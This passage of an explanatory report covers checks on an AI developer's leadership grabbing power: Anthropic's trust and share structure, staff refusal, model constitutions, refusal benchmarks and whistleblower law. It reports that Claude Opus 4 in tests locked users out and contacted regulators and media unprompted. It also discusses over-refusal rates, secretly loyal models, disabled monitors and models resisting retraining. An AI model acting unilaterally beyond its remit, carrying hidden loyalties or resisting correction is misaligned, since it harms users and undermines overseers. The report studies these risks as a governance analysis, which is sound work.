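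Other trustees therefore chose three of the four, although the company chose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

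According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Short terms let them drop a colleague who neglects the job, but also let a majority drop one who asks awkward questions. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Although this notice gives leaders no veto, they learn in advance who will help choose their overseers and have time to lobby.

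The trustees own no stake in Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, a trustee could support a decision that halved the company's share price and be no poorer. Trustees could still receive a fee, however, and Anthropic did not state in its 2023 description whether it pays them. A large fee could matter to a trustee because their colleagues vote every year on whether to reappoint them.

None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body may be good enough to judge a chief executive's honesty, but it is less useful when the executive offers a technical explanation for an odd use of a model, because most people who could assess the explanation work for the company.

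### Four seats out of seven

The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They can advise, and they can replace directors who ignore the company's mission.

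The directors elected by the trust have not always held a majority in practice. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others for more than four months, because the trustees had not filled the seat.

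Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires extra approval. If that approval has to come from the founders or the company, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The trust kept its four seats, but most other voting power moved to the founders. Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock.

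| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of general votes, one per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

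General votes decide most shareholder questions, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of those three directors. The founders' 50.1% now decides all three elections, so every director answers either to the trust or to the founders. The investors' director might once also have resisted the chief executive, but the trust is more important now because only it can put someone on the board against the founders' wishes.

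The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Lichtenberg writes that they could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If most of them cannot agree, that share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Control could become more concentrated as founders leave, since four founders can direct a majority of general votes today, but two would be enough if only three were left. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

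At that point, KSL reports, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. This would slow a hostile buyer, who could not replace all the elected directors in one year. It would also leave the trust with the most power in the company, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

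Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic but have no general voting rights, so neither can pressure the trustees by threatening to vote against them. But they supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic, but a supplier can matter a great deal in a crisis. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire him and OpenAI's staff, and he was reinstated within days.

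### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment, and in 2023 it included three ways to change the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls it a "kill switch", because investors could use it to get rid of the trustees.

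According to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an older charter set one threshold at 85% of general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. Three quarters of the board also had to approve an amendment affecting the trust. By September 2026, the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops inferred that any remaining override had to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public in early October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could appoint. These secret terms make the trust a less credible commitment because outsiders cannot tell who can override it.

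The override was designed to protect investors from the trustees. Even if it survived, the listing has changed who could use it. If it still takes 85% of general votes, investors could not use it without the founders, because Class A shares carry only 49.9%. Even with the founders' 50.1%, an override would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of all Class A votes.

Mowshowitz goes further and reads the S-1 as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, people inside the company now hold the override. The new share classes fit this reading, since the founders' 50.1% does not count when the trust elects its directors, and a joint override would need another class of voters, such as the holders of Class E. But the existence of Class E does not prove it. Popular AI describes employees as voting on specified protections, which could mean that they help to remove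 the trust's powers or that nobody can remove those powers without them, with opposite effects on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible, but outsiders should not treat it as settled. It also matters a great deal whether such a vote could only reverse a single decision or could abolish the trust.

The founders probably cannot end the trust alone. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would damage that class's special rights, so a majority of general votes is not enough to strip the Class T share of its powers. The courts have sometimes let companies avoid this vote by changing shareholders' rights through a merger, depending on the charter's wording.

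If employees do have a say, they might not restrain the founders much. Most OpenAI employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, when they had heard little of the case against him. Leadership also decides whom to hire and dismiss, and could shrink the electorate by replacing staff with AI systems. But a rogue chief executive who needed employees' support would also have to win over three other founders and explain to thousands of people why the trustees had to go, which would be hard to do in secret.

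### A secret order from the chief executive

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's chief executive tells a few trusted engineers to use an unreleased model for a political project and keep it secret.

The trustees would probably not hear about it from the company. Anthropic has to notify them before certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Running a model on Anthropic's usual computers is not a transfer. The trustees can also request any information they reasonably need, but they would have to know what to ask for. Morley and colleagues add that the company may withhold some material, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also relies partly on the chief executive to report decisions about risk, and in this case he would have a reason to conceal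 them.

The trustees' best hope is that an engineer will report a power grab, perhaps to one of them or to the board's safety and risk committee. In October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Even then, the trustees could not forbid the project, because they have no authority over daily management. The directors could order the chief executive to stop and dismiss him if he refused. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model, so a chief executive might argue that internal use was his decision too. But if the trust's four seats were full and all four directors agreed, they could outvote the other three and dismiss him the same day. With one seat empty, the vote could tie at three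 to three, and the motion to dismiss him would fail.

The trustees would need to replace directors only if their own appointees hesitated. On paper, they could do so very quickly. The trust is the only holder of Class T stock, and Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. But if replacing directors also requires a majority of trustees, two of the current four could block it. Removing a hesitant director without a successor ready would make matters worse, because the trust's side would lose a seat.

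The trustees might realistically need a week to gather evidence they trusted and two days to meet and decide. Finding directors willing to confront a famous chief executive could take three weeks, which is fast compared with the months that Kreps's seat was vacant. The new directors would want another week to confirm the accusation. That adds up to 37 days, about ten times as long as OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

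The trustees could shorten this considerably by keeping a list of people who have agreed to join the board at a day's notice. They could also use their right to information to ask for regular access to records of internal use, so they wouldn't have to wait for an engineer to come forward. Once they knew, they could speak out. Anthropic already lets them write the closing commentary in its annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), but a yearly statement in a document the company publishes is no use in an emergency.

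### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, looked for companies that take money from profit-seeking investors but let self-appointed guardians override those investors for the sake of a mission. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, they found only one, an ice cream maker. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-driven owners but no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the bodies that control these two companies want much the same things as the investors.

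Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it accepted an 11-member board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. Only a majority of those nine could have one of them removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The arrangement lasted about two decades without an open dispute. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

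In July 2021, the independent directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a line saying the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors had not agreed to this. The employees who ran the website answered to the chief executive, so the directors had to send their objection to NBC.

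At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund sold a $111 million holding. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period, but nobody can say how much of that loss the boycott caused. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time, and a news report they cite for the fall attributes it in the headline to rising commodity prices.

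Unilever then bypassed the directors in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued in July, after the deal had closed, and settled in December. They won some money for causes they supported, but the sales could continue indefinitely. More lawsuits followed. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her position that December.

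Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians both harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They describe the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman the same way. They conclude from these two cases that guardians whom investors cannot remove are dangerous, and that Anthropic's kill switch may explain why it has avoided a similar disaster. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

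Two cases are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's went twenty years without a public crisis. Its independent directors failed partly because they started a dispute that their founding documents arguably did not authorise, but mostly because Unilever controlled the website, the money and the trademarks. They had legal authority over the brand but no practical way to stop its owner from transferring part of it, and they went to court only after the transfer was complete. Anthropic's trust is better protected against this manoeuvre because the company must warn it before transferring a powerful model.

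### Who oversees the trustees

Fried and Reiter want investors to be able to remove guardians who do too much. They also report the more common criticism that guardians do too little because they give in to investors, founders and business partners. They acknowledge that this kill switch reduces the danger of guardians doing too much but increases the danger of them doing too little.

Which danger is worse depends on the decision. Reasonable people can disagree about whether Anthropic should delay a profitable product for the sake of humanity, and five trustees who answer to nobody could do a lot of damage by deciding wrongly. Stopping a power grab is a narrower task, and most investors and employees would agree that someone should do it. The trustees' main difficulty would be knowing whether one was happening.

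The costs of the two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Suppose that dismissing an innocent chief executive costs 1 and failing to stop a real power grab costs 50. If the chance that the accusation is true is *p*, acting is better on average when

50*p* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/51.

On these invented numbers, trustees should act on a suspicion that has just a 2% chance of being right. But they would then be wrong about 49 times out of 50, and after the first few false alarms neither staff nor investors would support them. Fried and Reiter's worry applies strongly here. The trustees' only remedy is the drastic one of changing the board. If they could instead freeze a model's internal use for a few days while someone checked the logs, a false alarm would do much less harm, and they could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

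Who holds an override matters as much as whether one exists. Investors might dismiss trustees for costing them money, and a chief executive could exploit that, but investors have little reason to help with a coup. The founders, however, include the people the trust is supposed to restrain. An override that founders can use with the employees' help would offer the weakest protection when the trust is most needed.

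The trustees could become a danger themselves. Three of them form a majority even when all five seats are full, and trustees choose their own colleagues and can stay indefinitely. While the Class F share exists, the founders can outvote them on general matters. Once it is gone, a group of three trustees could fill most of the board with allies, install a chief executive of their choice and gain control of Anthropic's models. The company has the right to enforce the trust agreement in court, but the directors deciding whether to sue would owe their seats to those three trustees. Enforcement would then fall to the larger stockholders, who would first have to discover the problem.

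OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold its foundation to its charitable purpose. Anthropic began as a company, and the enforcers that Morley and colleagues list are all private. Anthropic could ask a court or a public official to take on a similar role, with power to remove a trustee for betraying the trust's purpose but not for being too cautious. This would make the trustees accountable without giving that power to the founders. It would also address the court's concern in the Bishop of Durham's case that nobody was in a position to complain.

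## Refusal by staff and by the AI models themselves

Directors and trustees have authority over a chief executive but often don't know what is happening inside the company. Employees know more because they do the work, and although they have no authority to forbid it, they can refuse to take part. A leader who needs many people's help cannot go ahead if enough of them refuse. In 2024, South Korea's soldiers slowed their president's seizure of power partly by stalling.

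Suppose a secret project needs 50 engineers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the project needs only five engineers, the chance is 77%.

Staff refusal can stop a power grab only if the leader needs the people who refuse. If a replacement is available, a refusal only causes delay, as when Nixon went down the list of Justice Department officials until Bork agreed to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Staff also watch one another before deciding whether to refuse, which can work in the leader's favour. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

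### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

The best-known refusal by technology workers concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it soon pledged not to develop AI for weapons. But the programme continued, and Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* notes that Palantir and other contractors picked up the work. Google's staff could end only their own company's involvement. An executive who wanted to misuse an unreleased model would find it harder than the Pentagon did to turn to another company.

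In April 2026, Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 100 employees had already urged Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to refuse any deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. More than 600 then signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. An early count of about 580 signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that the signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power".

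Google signed the deal the same day, according to The Decoder. The number of signatures later grew to around 1,000. Members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of a union drive aimed at ending military use of Google's AI, Fortune (2026) reports. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published that July, the research scientist Alex Turner described his failed attempts to stop the deal from inside the company. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over Google's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

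Google had become better able to resist pressure from its staff. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former engineer who had resigned over Maven and who said that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened employees' position, and in 2024 Google fired more than two dozen people who had protested against a contract with Israel. Google also faced competition from OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

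Protest achieved more at OpenAI. After the company signed its own Pentagon deal, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Because customers protested too, it is hard to say how much the staff would have achieved alone.

Employees' reaction to a lawful defence contract is a poor guide to how they would react to a coup, which would horrify many people who have no objection to working with the military. It is more worrying that Google's staff knew so little about the contract. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Employees learned from news stories shared in group chats that Google had signed. Employees can only refuse to join a project they know about, and if a company can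 keep a major contract from the people who build its models, an executive could probably hide a small internal project from most of them.

### Fewer people to ask

AI is also reducing the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. If agent and human workdays were interchangeable, people would supply about 15% of the effort, and a project that once needed 50 engineers would need seven or eight.

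If each engineer independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 8% with 50 engineers and 70% with seven. A leader who needs only seven people can also choose the most loyal. If each of them has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven cooperate is 93%.

The calculation exaggerates how far this has gone. A day of an agent's work does not replace a day of a person's, and people still make the main decisions. The employees who remain may also be harder to replace, so a single refusal could matter more. But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation and smaller workforces had already made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's work on Maven.

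### What developers tell their models

If AI systems replace the people who might have refused, developers could train the systems to refuse instead. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it tries to give Claude. It says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Anthropic's reason is the same as Forethought's, that AI could otherwise let a would-be ruler do without other people's cooperation.

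Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by the methods used, whether others can still hold the person to account, and whether the action is open or concealed. It absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, and leaves lesser cases to Claude's judgement.

The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says it also trains some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the document. An executive with access to a specialised model might therefore never face the refusal Anthropic promises the public.

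OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

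Anthropic wants Claude itself to refuse to help with a power grab, and names Anthropic as a possible wrongdoer. OpenAI's 2025 red lines, by contrast, were promises about what the company would allow, and they did not mention requests from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI ranks above its customers. The 2025 version of the Model Spec did include some "root" rules that even OpenAI's own messages to a model could not override, such as one against contributing to catastrophic risks, but OpenAI writes those rules.

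### Testing whether models refuse

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct published test of refusal by AI models. The researchers wrote 576 requests for advice in which the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, to reduce someone else's power, or to gain power by taking it from someone else. They called the last kind power grabbing, so their term covers much more than attempts to take over a state. Another 192 requests didn't affect anyone's power but involved other things that models often refuse, such as dark fiction. The researchers sent every request to 24 models, half American and half Chinese, and had another AI model judge whether each answer was a refusal.

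On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone. They refused 41.3% of power-grabbing requests when the party losing power was a whole society and 13.8% when it was an individual.

These low refusal rates are less alarming than they look, because none of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful means and some described ordinary ambition. In one, a recent graduate wants a new post with sole control over a national research archive's licensing terms, which its contributors currently decide by vote. A reasonable adviser might help. The models also refused 20.3% of the requests that shifted nobody's power, so many of the refusals may reflect general caution. But refusals of those requests did not rise with the number of people affected, which suggests that the models do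 respond to how many people would lose power.

The test does not show whether a model would refuse its own developer's chief executive. Martorell and colleagues used models available to customers, sent one message at a time, and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning reasoning on made refusals less common. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models.

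Even a model that usually refuses differs from a group of people who might refuse, because its copies share the same training. A leader who uses 10,000 copies therefore does not face 10,000 independent chances of refusal. If all copies decide alike, the model would have to refuse about 92% of the time to match the chance that at least one of the 50 engineers in the earlier example refuses, even though each engineer had only a 5% chance of refusing.

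### Who trains the model to refuse

The people a model is supposed to refuse also direct its training. OpenAI says it writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution does not specify who controls or must approve changes to it. A leader who expects a model to refuse can have the company change the model or train another under different rules.

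Powerful customers have already asked for such changes. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Decoder reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Unlike the Pentagon, which had to negotiate, an AI developer's chief executive could simply order such changes.

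Anthropic has also limited how far Claude may go in resisting. If Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Training is imperfect, and Anthropic wants people to be able to correct a model whose values have turned out badly. A model that resisted retraining would be a stronger obstacle to a corrupt executive, but also much more dangerous if its judgement was wrong. Anthropic's choice is sensible, but it means that the people who control Claude's training can train it to stop refusing.

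One reply is that published rules are harder to abandon quietly because, as OpenAI argues, any change has to be explicit. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios for comparing its models' behaviour with the Spec. This helps with public models, but outsiders cannot test a model that only insiders can use. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the document and can have unintended effects, so even in a public model a deliberate departure could be mistaken for a bug.

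The other reply is that changing a model's rules takes many people. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, anyone in the company can comment, and staff from many departments approve the final version, so it would be hard to slip in a clause that favoured the chief executive. But a leader who wanted a secret model would leave the public document unchanged and would need only the people who train that model to cooperate.

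Refusal by existing models might help most when a leader tries to train an obedient successor. If the models declined to help, the leader would need human engineers again, and more people would have a chance to object. This works only if the leader has no other capable model that would comply, but developers already have "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions without refusing.

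### Models that report wrongdoing

A model could also report wrongdoing that it sees. In May 2025, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4, including scenarios in which the model could run commands on a computer, had instructions to take initiative and came across serious wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to the media and police. In one scenario, it emailed regulators after finding signs that a drug company had falsified clinical trial data. Anthropic had not set out to train this behavior, and it advised customers to be careful with instructions that encourage this much initiative.

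The case for allowing models to report is that they may be the only witnesses. If an executive attempts a power grab with a few loyal researchers, all of them may want to keep it secret, but the model receives their requests and does much of the work. Even a modest chance that it would report them could deter the attempt.

However, a model that reports misconduct often cannot check what it has been told. Someone could feed it false evidence to get an innocent person investigated, and it might mistake a test or fiction for a crime. Customers would hesitate to give it confidential material. A model that contacts the police on its own judgement would be hard to distinguish from one that had escaped its developer's control. Anthropic accepts in its constitution for Claude that unauthorised reporting of severe misconduct could be right in principle once a model has exhausted other options. For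 now it tells Claude to rule this out, because it thinks Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

Much of the risk depends on where the reports go. Suppose each of the roughly 30,000 agents working at Anthropic does one task a day, and one task in 10,000 wrongly looks like serious misconduct. That would produce three false reports a day, or about 1,100 a year. Police or journalists who received them would soon stop reading, and the company would have leaked a lot of confidential material. A small staff working for the board's safety committee could check three reports a day without much trouble.

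The constitution allows for this, because Claude may report concerns through a channel that someone with the authority has approved. A channel that reached the Long-Term Benefit Trust directly would make the trustees less dependent on what the company tells them, whereas one that ended at the chief executive's office would be useless against the chief executive. The trustees would also need a reliable list of every model the company runs, because the channel would cover only the models connected to it.

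## Whistleblowing against a developer's own leadership

An employee who refuses to join a power grab can slow it down, but the leader can often find someone else to do the work. Reporting it to a director, a trustee or a prosecutor may achieve more. The employee has to notice the project, recognise that it is wrong, collect evidence without breaking the law, choose whom to tell and persuade them. Somebody with enough authority then has to act in time. Leaders can interfere at each step, often months beforehand, by deciding who sees what, which reporting channels exist and what agreements employees sign.

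Suppose an executive has a few engineers train a secret loyalty to himself into the company's next model. The model has not been released and has not yet harmed anyone.

### How many people know

If 100 people know enough to report the project, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If only five people know, that chance falls to about 10%, and each would need a 33% chance of reporting it to bring the total back to 87%.

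An executive can cause this drop without threatening anyone, by keeping the team small and giving more work to AI agents. The executive also chooses the team, so even 2% may be too high. Models that report wrongdoing could add witnesses, but only if their reports reach someone outside leadership's control.

The calculation may exaggerate the value of a large group, because people are less likely to act when they think others will. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five such listeners acted independently, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, about the same as for one person listening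 alone. But people on a secret project have months to think, and reporting it could end their careers, so the result may not carry over.

### Recognising the project and proving it

The engineers may not know what they are building. One might write training examples in which the model prioritizes the executive's instructions, believing the examples are for a test of how the model handles impersonators. Another might switch off a monitor that keeps raising false alarms. Only someone who saw several of these tasks together would have reason to suspect a plot, and even that person might not be able to name a law the executive had broken.

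Insiders have exposed the unapproved use of an unreleased model before. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*, Microsoft denied the test, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press. The public learned of the 2022 test only in June 2024, and a power grab might be over in far less time than that.

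A whistleblower also needs evidence, and collecting it can look like theft. The whistleblowing policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January lists exfiltrating internal information and disclosing confidential information to third parties as examples of misconduct, though it allows employees to take documents when the law protects them. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody can be held liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the Act may not protect an employee who reports a secret loyalty, because planting one may not be illegal.

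A cautious witness would write down dates, file names and who gave which instruction, take the notes to a lawyer, and leave copying the files to investigators with legal powers. But leadership controls the logs and might delete the evidence before investigators ask for it. Monitoring meant to catch disloyal staff could also expose the witness. For example, the AI monitors that Anthropic plans for its development logs might flag an engineer who suddenly opens a colleague's training files, and leadership could identify the engineer if it reads the alerts.

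### Whom the law protects

California gives AI employees two levels of whistleblower protection. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects "covered employees" who report certain dangers, even if nothing illegal has happened. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". All other employees have only the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

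Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees under SB 53. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the team that handles catastrophic risks. An engineer who prepares training data and notices something odd might be in neither group. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late changes that narrowed who qualifies.

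| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53's rules for developers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
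| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, directors and others connected through work | Actual or potential breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former AI employees | Violations of law and failures to respond to substantial dangers | Congress, federal authorities, the employer |

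### Would the laws cover a secret loyalty?

SB 53 applies to foreseeable and material risks even if no harm has occurred, but only to certain kinds. The model must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

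A secretly loyal model that follows its master's orders has human oversight, though of the wrong kind. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that SB 53 does not cover an attack or murder that a person directs a model to commit, whatever the scale. The witness's best argument would be that the model evades the control of both the company and its customers. The executive's lawyers could reply that the developer controls the model through its chief executive. The witness would also have to connect the loyalty to mass casualties or enormous losses, which a bloodless coup might not cause.

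It may be easier to show that the company has broken SB 53's other rules. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and must not make materially misleading statements about them. If a framework requires a review of changes to a model's training and the executive skipped it, any employee could report the breach under California's general law. But leadership writes the framework, so employees may have little to report if it contains few commitments about internal use.

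European law sets a lower bar for protection in some respects. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report reasonable suspicions, including about breaches that have not yet happened. It also protects them from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to public security and society as a whole, and a company that had secretly made its model loyal to its chief executive could hardly have met this requirement honestly. But the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so they might not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

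The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection for people who report through it began only in August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would probably have to rely on American law for protection against being fired.

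The proposed US law fits the test case best. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), it would protect people who report failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. A hidden loyalty in a model that the armed forces might buy is plausibly a danger to national security, even before anyone has used that loyalty. The bill has no casualty threshold, and it would stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

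Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. It had not advanced further by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If the original bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

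### When the report goes to the company

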